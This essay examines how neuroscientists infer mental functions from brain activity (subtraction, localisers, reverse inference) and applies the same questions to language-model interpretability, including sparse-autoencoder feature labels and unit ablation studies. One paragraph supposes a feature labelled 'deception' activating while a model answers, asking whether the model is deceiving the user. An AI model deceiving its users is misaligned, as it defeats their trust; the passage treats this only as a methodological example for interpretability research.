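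The philosopher Adina Roskies (2009) lists Van Orden and Paap among several "extremely deflationary" critics of neuroimaging. In a separate reply to them, she argues that they are wrong to call subtraction fundamentally flawed, unfalsifiable and unable to tell us anything about the nature of the mind, although she accepts that some of their criticisms are justified.

### Results that would count against subtraction

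Roskies seems to be right about the charge of unfalsifiability, because researchers have tested pure insertion and seen it fail. *Mapping Neural Interactivity onto Regional Activity* (Jennings, McIntosh and Kapur, 1998) describes PET scans of 12 people who read nouns and decided either whether the word named something living or whether it contained the letter "a". The researchers designed the two tasks to differ only in the use of the word's meaning. People did each task three times and answered by clicking a mouse, by speaking or silently in their heads.

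Subtracting the letter task left different areas depending on how people answered, which should not happen if judging the meaning simply adds something to the rest of the task. An area in the left inferior frontal gyrus was more active for meaning in all three cases, but the increase was largest with the mouse, smaller with speech and very small with silent answers. Other areas appeared in only some cases. One in the left superior temporal gyrus, for example, appeared only with the mouse. Jennings and colleagues also tested people's memory for the words afterwards and found no sign that they had tried less hard in one version than in another, which makes differences in effort a less likely explanation.

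This result supports Roskies's point that data can count against the assumption behind subtraction. It also supports Van Orden and Paap, because the assumption failed in a carefully designed comparison. A laboratory that had used only the mouse would have published a list of "semantic" areas, several of which depended on the mouse.

Jennings and colleagues still looked for what the three versions had in common. They modelled how activity in each of eight regions influenced activity in the others, and found that the strength of some connections did not differ significantly with the way people answered, while the strength of the rest did. They suggest that the stable connections are largely responsible for processing meaning. This evidence is only suggestive, because a study of 12 people can easily miss a real difference, and the researchers picked out the stable connections after looking at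 the results.

The assumption sometimes holds. *Timing the Brain* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a number was above or below five. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene divided the task into identifying the number, comparing it with five, choosing a response and checking for errors. Writing "three" instead of "3" should slow only the first stage, and using a number closer to five should slow only the comparison. The effects on reaction time were additive, as the assumption predicts. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory*, a study of a patient with a selective loss of short-term memory, concludes that subtraction works at least for the short-term storage of speech sounds, but warns that operations involving meaning may be different. Case Western Reserve University has publicised the cognitive scientist Anthony Jack's claim that "study after study" shows the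 assumption to be false, which is too sweeping if it means that the assumption always fails.

Effects that add up do not show that the mind has separate components. Henson (2011) makes this point about a similar number task in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*. Suppose that spelling out the number adds 40 milliseconds and using a close number adds 60. Two separate stages would make these delays add up, but so would a single process that takes longer as the overall difficulty rises. An interaction doesn't settle the question either, because a single process can respond non-linearly to difficulty.

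Henson recommends looking for a reversed association, which requires two measures and at least three conditions. For example, region X might respond to three tasks with strengths of 1, 2 and 3, and region Y with strengths of 1, 3 and 2. Suppose each region's signal consistently rises or consistently falls as the process it reflects becomes more active. If both regions reflected the same single process, the same task would then produce the middle response in both. Here the second task produces the middle response in X and the third task produces it in Y, so there must be at least two processes.

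This is a good answer to the first step of Van Orden and Paap's argument, because the researcher did not have to assume that separate components exist. The researcher assumed only that the signal moves consistently in one direction with the process, which is a much weaker assumption than pure insertion. But the conclusion is also weaker, because the researcher learns only that there is more than one process, not what the processes are. The labels "semantic" and "attentional" still have to come from a theory of the tasks.

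### Starting from the region

One way to rely less on such a theory might be to choose a brain region first and then investigate its functions, as Genon, Reid and colleagues proposed in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (2018). They point out that most studies start with a mental function and look for its place in the brain, which is a poor way to learn what any given region does.

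Genon and colleagues distinguish a region's *behavioural functions*, such as episodic memory or visual attention, from its *operation-function*, the computation that it contributes to all of them. (This is close to Bergeron's distinction between uses and workings.) The procedure for finding it has four steps:

1. Choose a region, such as the anterior insula or the hippocampus.
2. Search a database of published scans for every experiment that reported a peak of activity there.
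3. Work out which kinds of task activate the region more often than one would expect, given how often it is active in general and how common each kind of task is in the database.
4. Propose a single operation that would explain the whole list.

In one application, researchers found that part of the left premotor cortex was active when people recalled facts, imagined scenes or practised deception. All three tasks require people to think beyond their actual place, time or point of view, which suggested that the region contributes some form of abstraction. Researchers studying deception alone would have had little reason to propose this.

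The method still has the original problem, because the databases consist of studies that started from mental functions, as Genon and colleagues acknowledge. In BrainMap, one of the two databases they discuss, people label each experiment using a list of categories that experts drew up. The other, Neurosynth, automatically tags each paper with the words that occur often in its abstract, so the tags reflect what the researchers (or their reviewers) wanted to discuss. Neurosynth also includes studies that looked only at a chosen region, and Genon and colleagues warn of "self-fulfilling prophecies". If researchers who study remembering keep looking in the hippocampus, the database will link the two more and more strongly.

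As a partial remedy, they suggest adding evidence from large samples such as the UK Biobank, where researchers can relate the size or thickness of a brain region to people's test scores and habits. These brain measurements don't depend on a contrast between two tasks, but somebody still has to decide what each test measures, for example that a word-list test measures memory.

In *The mirage of big-data phrenology*, De Brigard and Gessell attack the proposal at each of its levels, starting with the region. Korbinian Brodmann divided the insula into a front and a back part in 1909. By 1940 another anatomist had distinguished 26 areas in it by their cells and fibres, at least eight of them inside Brodmann's front part, so it is far from obvious that the front part has a single function. The same cluster of activity can also fall in different regions depending on which brain atlas a researcher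 uses. In a survey of 159 experts on language and the brain, only half chose the most popular definition of Broca's area.

De Brigard and Gessell also doubt that a longer list of tasks would narrow down the operation. Computational models of what the hippocampus does have instead multiplied, from a couple forty years ago to enough to fill whole volumes now, because researchers fit each model to data from a particular kind of task. A few recent models unite two lines of work, but none of them followed automatically from having more data. The best model might also not match the region's borders, since one of the main pathways through the hippocampus seems to include areas that anatomists have not traditionally counted as part of it.

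Their last objection is that people are scanned while performing tasks, and researchers then interpret performance in those tasks as a sign of mental functions. In the n-back task, for example, people watch a series of items and report when one matches the item a certain number of steps earlier. Researchers widely use this to measure working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time. But one study found no correlation between people's scores on it and their ability to repeat a list of digits backwards, another common test of working memory, and a recent simulation suggests that the task also draws on long-term memory. If the label is wrong, it will be wrong in hundreds of studies, and De Brigard and Gessell argue that such mistakes, unlike noise, won't average out.

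The objection about labels seems the most serious. The objection about regions shows that choosing a region depends on theory. But an anatomist who divides the insula by its cells relies on a theory about cells, which doesn't imply that the front part maintains attention or has any other function. The mistakes this theory leads to may be serious without being circular. A unit in a language model has exact borders, so researchers don't have to choose between rival atlases, but they still have to name the kinds of text that activate it.

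### Revising the list of mental functions

If the labels are the problem, perhaps researchers should change them. Genon and colleagues think it unlikely that present psychological categories match the brain's functional divisions. They argue that researchers should use well-tested evidence about the brain to revise theories of the mind, and they suggest that one mark of a good set of categories is that it helps clinicians diagnose patients.

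Evidence from brain damage has led researchers to revise their categories of mental function before. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M., who afterwards could not form new memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner found that he still improved with practice at tracing a shape he could see only in a mirror, although he did not remember having practised. This helped persuade researchers to divide "memory" into several kinds. The revision was not circular, because anyone could observe that H.M. improved and that he did not remember practising, whatever they believed about the hippocampus. De Brigard and Gessell warn, however, that researchers also relied on a single test of repeating digits to conclude that his working memory was intact.

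New labels can also be too general. In 2005, Cathy Price and Karl Friston proposed describing each region in terms abstract enough to cover all the tasks that activate it. For a part of the fusiform gyrus they suggested "sensorimotor integration". The philosopher Colin Klein objected that such a label hardly constrains theories of the mind, because it is difficult to think of one that would conflict with some sensorimotor integration taking place. De Brigard and Gessell make the same complaint about "task engagement maintenance", the role that Genon and colleagues suggest for the anterior insula.

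The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa proposes the more radical step of replacing the traditional categories with behavioural functions described in evolutionary terms, and linking these to changing networks instead of fixed regions. *Not Every Thing Must Go* (2022) supports considerable revision but argues that going this far may be counterproductive. One difficulty with any wholesale replacement is that researchers need a way to describe existing experiments while they look for better terms, and they described nearly all of those experiments in the old terms.

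### Testing a theory with instruments that depend on it

None of these proposals removes theory from the measurement. But physicists also need theories to read their instruments, and they do not all argue in circles. The philosopher Clark Glymour explained how this is possible in *Theory and Evidence* (1980), where he called the method bootstrapping. In simplified form, it has three steps:

1. Use the observations, together with parts of the theory, to calculate every quantity in the hypothesis.
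2. Check whether the calculated quantities fit the hypothesis.
3. Check that other possible observations, put through the same calculations, would have contradicted it.

One of his examples is the gas law, PV = kT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a fixed amount of gas. Nobody can observe the constant k directly. If 2 litres of gas at 300 kelvin have a pressure of 100 kilopascals, the law gives k = 200/300, or about 0.67. This does not test the law, since any pressure would have given some value of k. Suppose the experimenter then compresses the gas to 1 litre at the same temperature. With the same k, the pressure should be 200 kilopascals, and a reading of 170 would count against the law. The second measurement therefore tests the law, even though the experimenter used the law to calculate k.

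A single subtraction doesn't test the theory used to interpret it, because the researcher can call whatever areas come out the areas for meaning. Jennings and colleagues in effect tested the theory by repeating the subtraction with different ways of answering. The theory that let them interpret the difference they found when participants answered with a mouse also implied that they would find the same difference when participants answered aloud or silently, and they did not. So in neuroscience, a measurement that depends on a theory can still test that theory. The language localiser passed a test of this kind when regions that Fedorenko and colleagues had found with written sentences also responded more strongly to spoken sentences than to control stimuli.

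The comparison with physics is weaker in two respects. First, the gas law predicts a number, whereas "this area processes meaning" predicts only that some difference should appear, and roughly where. Second, two mistakes can cancel out and let a false hypothesis pass. Glymour's remedy was to vary the evidence so that different tests rely on different parts of the theory, but all three comparisons by Jennings and colleagues used the same pair of word tasks. If judging whether something is alive involves an extra operation besides understanding the word, all three would have included it. Critics of Glymour also constructed artificial cases in which a hypothesis passes his test because of irrelevant evidence, so passing is not enough to show that the evidence supports the hypothesis.

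Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) deals with a harder case, in which scientists started without a trusted measure. To measure temperature by the expansion of mercury, they had to know how mercury expands as the temperature rises, which they couldn't find out without already measuring temperature. Thermometers filled with different liquids disagree between the freezing and boiling points of water, even if they agree at both points. In figures Chang reproduces, when a mercury thermometer reads 50 degrees, an alcohol one reads about 44 and a water one about 26.

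In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers without first assuming how any fluid expands, by requiring that instruments of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air. His test assumed only that a thing has one temperature at a time, which nobody in the dispute denied.

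Researchers can apply this test to localisers, and to some extent they already do. Marvi and colleagues compared two contrasts for the same region, and EvLab compares its language regions with networks in people at rest. But the test assumes that a person performs a given function in one place, which is the counterpart of Regnault's assumption, and critics deny it. Friston and Price describe patients who could still read after damage to either of two pathways in the left hemisphere, and one who read poorly after damage to both. If either pathway can support reading, two localisers for reading might pick out different regions and both be right. Agreement between localisers is therefore better evidence than disagreement. Even agreement doesn't show that the label is correct, because localisers, like thermometers, could all agree and still be wrong.

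Chang places Regnault's work in a longer process that he calls epistemic iteration, in which scientists start from a standard they know to be imperfect and use it to build a better one:

1. People relied on their sense of hot and cold.
2. They built simple instruments that showed which of two things was hotter, and trusted them because they agreed with the senses in clear cases.
3. They then trusted the instruments over the senses. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold, but the instrument gives one reading.
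4. They added fixed points and a numbered scale, and compared different fluids.
5. Lord Kelvin defined temperature through the theory of heat, independently of any particular fluid, and physicists used his definition to correct the air thermometer.

The process is not circular, because the later standards correct the earlier ones. Localisation could work the same way. Researchers use a rough idea of "language" to choose a contrast, and use the contrast to find a region. Tests of the region then show that the rough idea was wrong and help them choose a better contrast. EvLab's readiness to split or abandon its regions is the right attitude for this. The method also requires researchers to let results from the region change the category, and not to blame every result that doesn't fit on a badly designed task.

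Chang's account does not guarantee that the process will converge. Thermometry did converge, partly because temperature turned out to be a single quantity that affects gases, liquids and metals in regular ways. The growing number of models of the hippocampus may mean that neuroscientists are still at an early stage, or that the hippocampus performs no single operation.

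## Inferring a process from activity in a labelled component

Once a component has a label, researchers can use the label to interpret other experiments. For example, a region in the left fusiform gyrus is more active when people look at words than when they look at checkerboards. In 2000, Laurent Cohen and his colleagues concluded that the region identifies the visual forms of words. A researcher who accepts this label and later finds the region active during a different task may infer that this task also involves identifying word forms.

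Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, uses the term "reverse inference" for inferring that people are using process X because brain area Z is active. Most imaging studies support claims in the other direction, of the form "if people are using process X, area Z is active". In one of Poldrack's examples, the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, was activated when people playing an economic game punished players who had cheated. The researchers took this as a sign that punishing cheats is rewarding. In another example, the striatum of mother rats was more active when they suckled pups than when they received cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding than the drug.

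This inference is not deductively valid, because other processes might also activate the striatum. But it could still provide some evidence, and Poldrack set out to measure how much.

### Broca's area and language

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. In odds form, Bayes' rule is:

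odds after seeing the activity = odds before × P(active | process) / P(active | no process)

The vertical bar means "given". The fraction on the right is the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the activity supports the claim that the process is under way.

Poldrack estimated how strongly activity in Broca's area supports the inference that a person is using language. He used the BrainMap database, which then held 3,222 comparisons from 749 papers. He drew a cube 20 millimetres wide around a point in the left inferior frontal gyrus and counted the comparisons that reported activity inside it.

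| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Share active | 19.1% | 8.5% |

The Bayes factor is 19.1 / 8.5, or about 2.3. Someone who saw a 50% chance that a task involved language should therefore raise it to 69% on learning that the area was active, and someone who started at 10% should raise it only to about 20%. By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 moderate, and above 10 strong.

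Language experiments alone can't show how strongly activity in Broca's area supports a reverse inference to language, because that also depends on how often other comparisons activate the area. If the share of language comparisons that activate it stayed at 19.1% but the share of other comparisons was only 1%, the Bayes factor would be about 19. If both shares were 19.1%, the Bayes factor would be 1, and the activity would be no evidence at all. In BrainMap, 199 of the 365 comparisons that activated the cube were not about language.

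Smaller regions gave stronger evidence. A cube 4 millimetres wide around the same point had a Bayes factor of 4.5, and one 40 millimetres wide had a factor of 1.7. The region researchers usually call Broca's area has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so many inferences from activity there are probably weak.

These figures also depend on what neuroscientists choose to study. If they published many more experiments on some other task that activates the area, the 8.5% would rise and the Bayes factor would fall, even if the brain worked exactly as before. Poldrack lists bias in what enters the databases as an open question.

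Software now makes reverse inferences automatically, and its output is easy to misread. *Systems-level decoding reveals the cognitive and behavioral profile of the human intraparietal sulcus* describes a Neurosynth tool that sets the starting probability of every term at 50% to stop common terms from crowding out rare ones. With that setting, an output of 69% corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 2.3. The 69% can be read as the probability that the process took place only if 50% was a reasonable starting probability.

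Reverse inference becomes circular when its conclusions are counted as evidence for the label. Suppose researchers reclassified 50 of the 199 other comparisons as language because Broca's area was active and people must have been talking to themselves. Broca's area would then be active in 216 of 919 language comparisons and 149 of 2,303 others, and the Bayes factor would rise from 2.3 to 3.6 with no new data. This is circularity by presupposition, since the reclassified comparisons support the label only for someone who already accepts it.

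### Comparing two specific hypotheses

In 2014 the philosopher Edouard Machery defended reverse inference as a comparison between two particular hypotheses. Poldrack had instead compared "language" with "not language", which lumps together everything else a person might be doing. On Machery's analysis, the activity favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities (the likelihood ratio) measures how strongly. The researcher needs no starting odds, and the region only has to be more likely to respond under one hypothesis than under the other, even if it isn't selective for one process.

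Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people solve a puzzle by talking themselves through it or by picturing shapes. If Broca's area were active in 19% of tasks that use language and a hypothetical 2% of tasks that use mental pictures, activity there would favour talking by a ratio of 9.5. That is far stronger evidence than Poldrack's ratio of 2.3. The area's response to music wouldn't matter, because nobody thinks people use music to solve the puzzle.

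But the ratio can be smaller. *Fronto-thalamic networks and the left ventral thalamic nuclei play a key role in aphasia after thalamic stroke* notes that Broca's area is involved in processing actions and working memory as well as language. If the rival hypothesis were that people imagine moving the pieces by hand, and the area were active in 15% of such tasks, the ratio would be only 1.3.

Machery's version seems closer to how careful researchers reason, since they usually want to choose between a few theories. But it requires each hypothesis to imply how probable the activity is, and psychological theories rarely do. The comparison also can't show that the favoured hypothesis is true, because all the hypotheses could be wrong, or the favoured one could have been very unlikely to begin with.

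Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people as they considered moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save several others. They used activity in a few regions to infer that such "personal" dilemmas engage emotion more than impersonal ones do. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) objects that these regions take part in many processes, which makes the scans a very weak test of the theory. On Machery's account, this is a problem only if the activity is about as likely under the rival theory, on which people handle both kinds of dilemma without much emotion. Critics and defenders of the inference therefore both need to show how likely the activity would be if the rival theory were true.

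### Whether the label holds in a new task

In Poldrack's calculation, the prior odds depend on the task, but the Bayes factor pools data from all tasks. Machery's ratios also come from earlier experiments. Both inferences are therefore reliable only if the region behaves in the new task much as it did in the earlier ones. Friston and Henson raised a similar concern about localisers, and philosophers now debate whether parts of the brain have fixed functions.

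Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, calls the two sides invariantists, who hold that a part's function does not depend on context, and contextualists, who hold that it does. One of his test cases is MT, the area that localisers find by its response to motion. Neurons there signal the direction and speed of motion, but they also signal depth in the same way. Each responds most to a preferred direction or depth and less to values further away. Because the same neurons signal both, researchers can't split MT into a motion part and a depth part. Barack also sees no plausible single function that covers both and is specific enough to be useful.

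If MT is active while someone looks at a motionless scene, anyone who relies on the label "motion area" will infer that the person is processing motion, but the neurons may be signalling depth.

An invariantist could keep looking for one basic operation behind both responses, as Genon and colleagues recommend. De Brigard and Gessell note that researchers have linked the hippocampus to remembering events, navigating and imagining the future. If a single operation lay behind all of these, activity in the hippocampus would be a reliable sign of it. But researchers could not tell from that activity whether the person was remembering or navigating, which is usually what they want to know.

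The philosopher Daniel Burnston takes the contextualist side. He considers the objection that MT always has the same dispositions and merely exercises different ones at different times. He replies that researchers localise functions to explain what an area contributes to perception and behaviour, and that MT's contribution changes with the situation.

Barack defends an intermediate position, using the distinction in linguistics between competence and performance. People who speak English don't lose the ability when they are silent. Similarly, MT can be competent to signal both motion and depth at all times while performing only one of these functions in a given scene. Barack replies to Burnston that explanations in neuroscience are generalisations, not reports of single episodes, so a part can have a function that it is not performing. There are still limits on which functions a part can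 have. For example, MT never signals touch, which is good evidence that it lacks that competence.

This is a sensible account of what "motion area" could mean, but it doesn't justify reverse inference, which is a claim about the function MT is performing now. Barack himself accepts that nobody can say which function a part is performing without referring to its context, such as the input it receives. A researcher who knows that nothing in the scene moves can rule out a motion signal, but that conclusion comes mostly from looking at the scene rather than from MT's activity.

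Barack lists the philosopher Joseph McCaffrey among the contextualists, but McCaffrey argued in 2015 that brain areas have multiple functions in different ways, so no single account will suit them all. The nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, seems to support this. Sheila Reynolds and Kent Berridge injected rats there with a drug that disrupts excitatory signals, then watched whether the animals ate and drank or showed fear. Injections at the front produced appetite and injections at the back produced fear, whatever the surroundings. At many sites in between, the same rat's behaviour could switch from appetite in a quiet, home-like place to fear in a place with loud music. To infer "reward" from activity in this structure, a researcher would need to know which part of it was active and, for the middle, where the animal was.

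de Wit and Matheson (2022), in *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, go further than any of these. They argue that no specific computational description of a brain part can hold regardless of context, and that even the division of the brain into parts shifts with the task. Among their evidence is a study in which people watched videos while searching for either humans or vehicles. Almost every region of the cortex changed its responses to favour whatever the person was looking for.

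That result doesn't show that the regions changed what they compute, because a region could perform the same operation on an input that attention has strengthened. But a change in responses is still a problem for reverse inference, because the Bayes factor is calculated from responses. The practical solution is to estimate the Bayes factor from tasks that resemble the new one, though this usually leaves less data.

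### From a feature's label to what a model is doing

Researchers who study language models make the same kind of inference. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so they commonly label *features* instead, which they find with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rewrite the list of numbers at one layer, x, as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

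x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each d is a fixed list of the same length as x, and each z is the strength of one feature for the current token. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce x accurately with most of the z's at zero. The number of features, m, is typically tens of thousands or more.

There are too many features for anyone to label by hand. Researchers usually collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and ask a language model to label the feature by describing what they have in common. They then test the label by giving it to a language model and asking which passages in a new set activate the feature.

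A label can score well on this test and still be too broad. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers criticised an early scoring method for favouring recall, the share of a feature's activity that the label covers. For example, a feature might respond to "stop" only after "don't" or "can't". The label "the word *stop*" would cover all of its activity but would also wrongly predict activity in the phrase "bus stop".

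Even an accurate label describes the text that activates a feature, while the researcher often wants to know what the model is doing. Suppose the passages that most activate a feature are about people lying, and someone labels it "deception". Later the feature becomes active while the model answers a question. The model may be deceiving the user, but it might only be discussing deception or detecting that the user has lied. Because the labelling passages were all about lying, the researcher can't use them to estimate how much more active the feature is when the model itself lies, and so has no likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that the model is deceiving the user.

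### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether sensible labels show that a network has learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on altered versions of the same models:

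- In one version, random numbers replaced every parameter, with the same mean and variance as in the trained model.
- Another randomised everything except the parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers and back again.
- A third was the model as it stood before any training.
- The control kept the trained parameters but fed in fresh random numbers each time a token appeared, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

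Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, and used 32 features for each token. Heap and colleagues drew 100 features at random from each autoencoder and used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to label them. In the main test of a label, they gave the language model passages with certain tokens marked, and it had to judge whether those tokens activated the feature.

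On this test, the curves summarising success overlapped for the trained and randomised versions of the largest model, while the control was close to chance. In small models, features from the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than those from the trained versions. This fits a 2023 Anthropic finding that label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model shows how this can happen. It responded most strongly to the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. Its label began "Nouns denoting people who train others" and also mentioned units of measurement and abbreviations. Another feature, from the version that kept the trained token parameters, responded to "small", and its label described adjectives of size. The network's layers in that version had random parameters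 and merely turned the same word into similar numbers each time, although the label could suggest that they had learned to recognise descriptions of size.

The control fits this explanation. Its parameters were fully trained, but its features were almost impossible to label because a word no longer had a consistent effect on the input. If an average score is equally likely whether or not a large network has learned anything, the score has a Bayes factor of 1 for the claim that the network has learned something.

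Heap and colleagues leave open that autoencoders may find something of interest in trained models. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is zero if all the activity falls on one token and 3 bits if it is divided equally among eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features responded to many different words but still had labels that predicted their activity well. The randomised models had mostly single-word features at every depth. A label that holds across many different words is therefore better evidence of learning than a high average score. However, Heap and colleagues call their entropy measure preliminary, and they tested only the Pythia family.

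Later work has mostly supported the warning about scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In their most successful version, each dictionary entry had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). With one type of autoencoder, labels for these features were 88% accurate, compared with 90% for a normal autoencoder and 50% for guessing.

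That comparison makes random features look better than they are. An entry that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction originally perpendicular to it, so it can still learn a good deal. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed at random which inputs would activate each feature, and let the autoencoder learn only the thresholds and the dictionary, about 30% of features scored above 0.7. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

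Small differences in scores mean even less. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the texts, the sample of examples, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels, and found that these choices affected scores more than the type of autoencoder did.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests another check: retraining the autoencoder from a different random start to see whether the same features reappear. It compared a trained GPT-2 with a randomly initialised one and again found that features of the random network could get high label scores. But the random network's features did not reappear when the autoencoder was retrained. A feature that does reappear is more likely to reflect something about the network than an accident of training the autoencoder, though its label could still be wrong.

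## Functional localisers in language models and what ablation shows

Even if a component is labelled accurately, the model may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by ablating the units a localiser selected and seeing what gets worse. Removing units selected for language does a lot of damage, removing units selected for grammar does less, and the results for reasoning and social inference are mixed. The interpretation of these results depends largely on which other units the researchers removed for comparison.

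### Removing the language units

When AlKhamissi and colleagues ran the language localiser, they cut each of the 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words off after 12 tokens, so that the two kinds had the same length. For every unit, they recorded the size of its activity at the last token, ignoring whether the value was positive or negative. They then ranked the units with Welch's t-test and kept the top fraction, from 0.125% to 1% of all units. The test statistic is

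t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

where m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average activity for sentences and non-words, and s₁² and s₂² are the variances. Welch's version of the test allows the two variances to differ. The cut at 12 tokens has a side effect, because models usually split an invented word into several tokens. Twelve tokens may cover a whole sentence but only five or six non-words, so the two conditions match in tokens but not in words.

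AlKhamissi and colleagues then set the selected units to zero in ten models and tested each model on three sets of language tasks. SyntaxGym and BLiMP test grammar, and GLUE tests broader understanding. In BLiMP, a model compares two nearly identical sentences and passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. As a control, the researchers zeroed the same number of units, chosen at random from the rest of the model, and repeated this with three different draws.

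These are the average scores over the three sets of tasks, in per cent:

| Model | Intact | Top 0.125% removed | Random 0.125% removed | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 69.5 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 75.8 | 69.3 | 75.3 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 76.9 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| Mean of all ten models | 73.3 | 61.0 | 73.1 | 44.8 | 70.9 |

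When AlKhamissi and colleagues removed 0.125% of the units, the effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.8 for the language units and 0.1 for random ones. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. The effect varied widely between models. At that percentage, removing 46 language units from Gemma 2B lowered its score by 24 points, while removing 163 from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lowered its score by less than 2.

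With the top 1% of units removed, the models could hardly write. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B only repeated the word "fool", but it still finished the phrase when random units were removed instead. Within GLUE, performance fell sharply on judging whether a sentence is acceptable and whether its sentiment is positive, but only slightly on two tasks that involve drawing inferences. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that those two tasks rely partly on other units. Alternatively, the models may already have been close to guessing on them, so their scores had little room to fall.

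### New stimuli and brain scans

AlKhamissi and colleagues also checked what the selected units respond to, using new stimuli of four kinds:

- ordinary sentences
- the words of sentences in scrambled order
- "Jabberwocky" sentences, which keep the grammar but replace the content words with invented ones, as in "after the bonter melivered the perlen"
- scrambled Jabberwocky

The brain's language areas respond most to ordinary sentences, less to scrambled words and to Jabberwocky, and least to scrambled Jabberwocky. The models' language units showed a similar pattern on average, but random units did not. The language units also responded less to arithmetic, computer code and random characters than to sentences.

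The scrambled words are the most useful of these tests because they can expose units that only track common words. The selected units respond less strongly to them on average, which is evidence against most of them doing only that. But the average covers hundreds of units and ten models, so a minority of the units could still be tracking only common words.

The comparison with brain scans was less favourable. AlKhamissi and colleagues trained a regression to predict activity in people's language areas from the values of a model's units on the same sentences, then tested it on held-out sentences. They used two existing datasets, one with 5 people and one with 15. The language units predicted activity better than random units only when the sets were very small, up to 0.0625% of the model in one dataset and up to 0.25% in the other. At 1%, the size of what they call the language network, there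 was no significant difference in either. This is probably because information about a sentence is spread so widely through a model that a regression can recover it from almost any thousand units. The brain data do not support drawing the network's boundary at 1%.

### Reasoning and social inference

The same study found that localisers for reasoning and social inference selected units with the expected causal role in only a minority of models. AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted 100 sums using numbers between 100 and 200 with 100 sums using numbers up to 20 to localise reasoning, and 10 stories about false beliefs with 10 about outdated photographs to localise social inference. After ablating the selected units, they tested the models on 4,914 multiple-choice mathematics questions and on 620 short stories in which somebody moves an object, sometimes without another character seeing the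 move.

In Phi-3.5 Mini, removing the reasoning units lowered the mathematics score from 40% to 32%, while removing random units raised it to 42%. One would expect this if the localiser had found units that matter specifically for reasoning. In Qwen2.5 3B, removing the reasoning units lowered the score from 49% to 40%, but removing random units lowered it to 39%. On the social stories, removing Qwen2.5 3B's social units lowered its score from 71% to 67%, while removing random units lowered it to 53%.

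Removing Phi-3.5 Mini's social units lowered its accuracy on the social stories from 51% to 18% for questions about false beliefs but raised it from 86% to 98% for questions about true ones. Each question has two possible answers, so a model that had lost the ability would score about 50%. At 18%, the model was systematically choosing the wrong answer, probably the place where the object really was. Removing random units had almost the same effect, with scores of 18% and 97%. A researcher who used only the false-belief questions and ran no control could easily have mistaken the drop for a selective loss of social reasoning.

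*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) followed this up in 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, using three tests of theory of mind and three of mathematics. It compared removing the top 1% of units with two controls: removing random draws of units, repeated 15 times, and removing the 1% of units that were least active during the task. Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than both controls on any of the six tests. On one mathematics test, removing the least active units did significantly more damage than removing either the top units or the random ones.

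This is fairly strong evidence that these two localisers don't reliably find the units that matter, but it doesn't show that they never do. An average over 11 models can hide an effect present in three or four of them, and a test on five vision-language models would detect only large effects. The evidence also doesn't apply to the language localiser, which Jamaa and colleagues did not test.

Removing the units selected for arithmetic lowered scores on all three theory-of-mind tests more than removing the units selected for theory of mind. Some damage isn't surprising, because the human brain network that inspired the arithmetic localiser responds to almost every kind of demanding task. But if the units selected for theory of mind served that function in particular, removing them should have lowered the scores more than removing the units selected for arithmetic.

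The small number of stories may partly explain the poor results. In the earlier example of a model with some truly selective units, only 17% of the apparent selectivity remained on fresh stimuli with 10 stimuli per condition. With 100 per condition, 67% would remain. AlKhamissi and colleagues noticed that the social units were scattered more widely across the layers than the others, and suggested the small sample as a possible cause.

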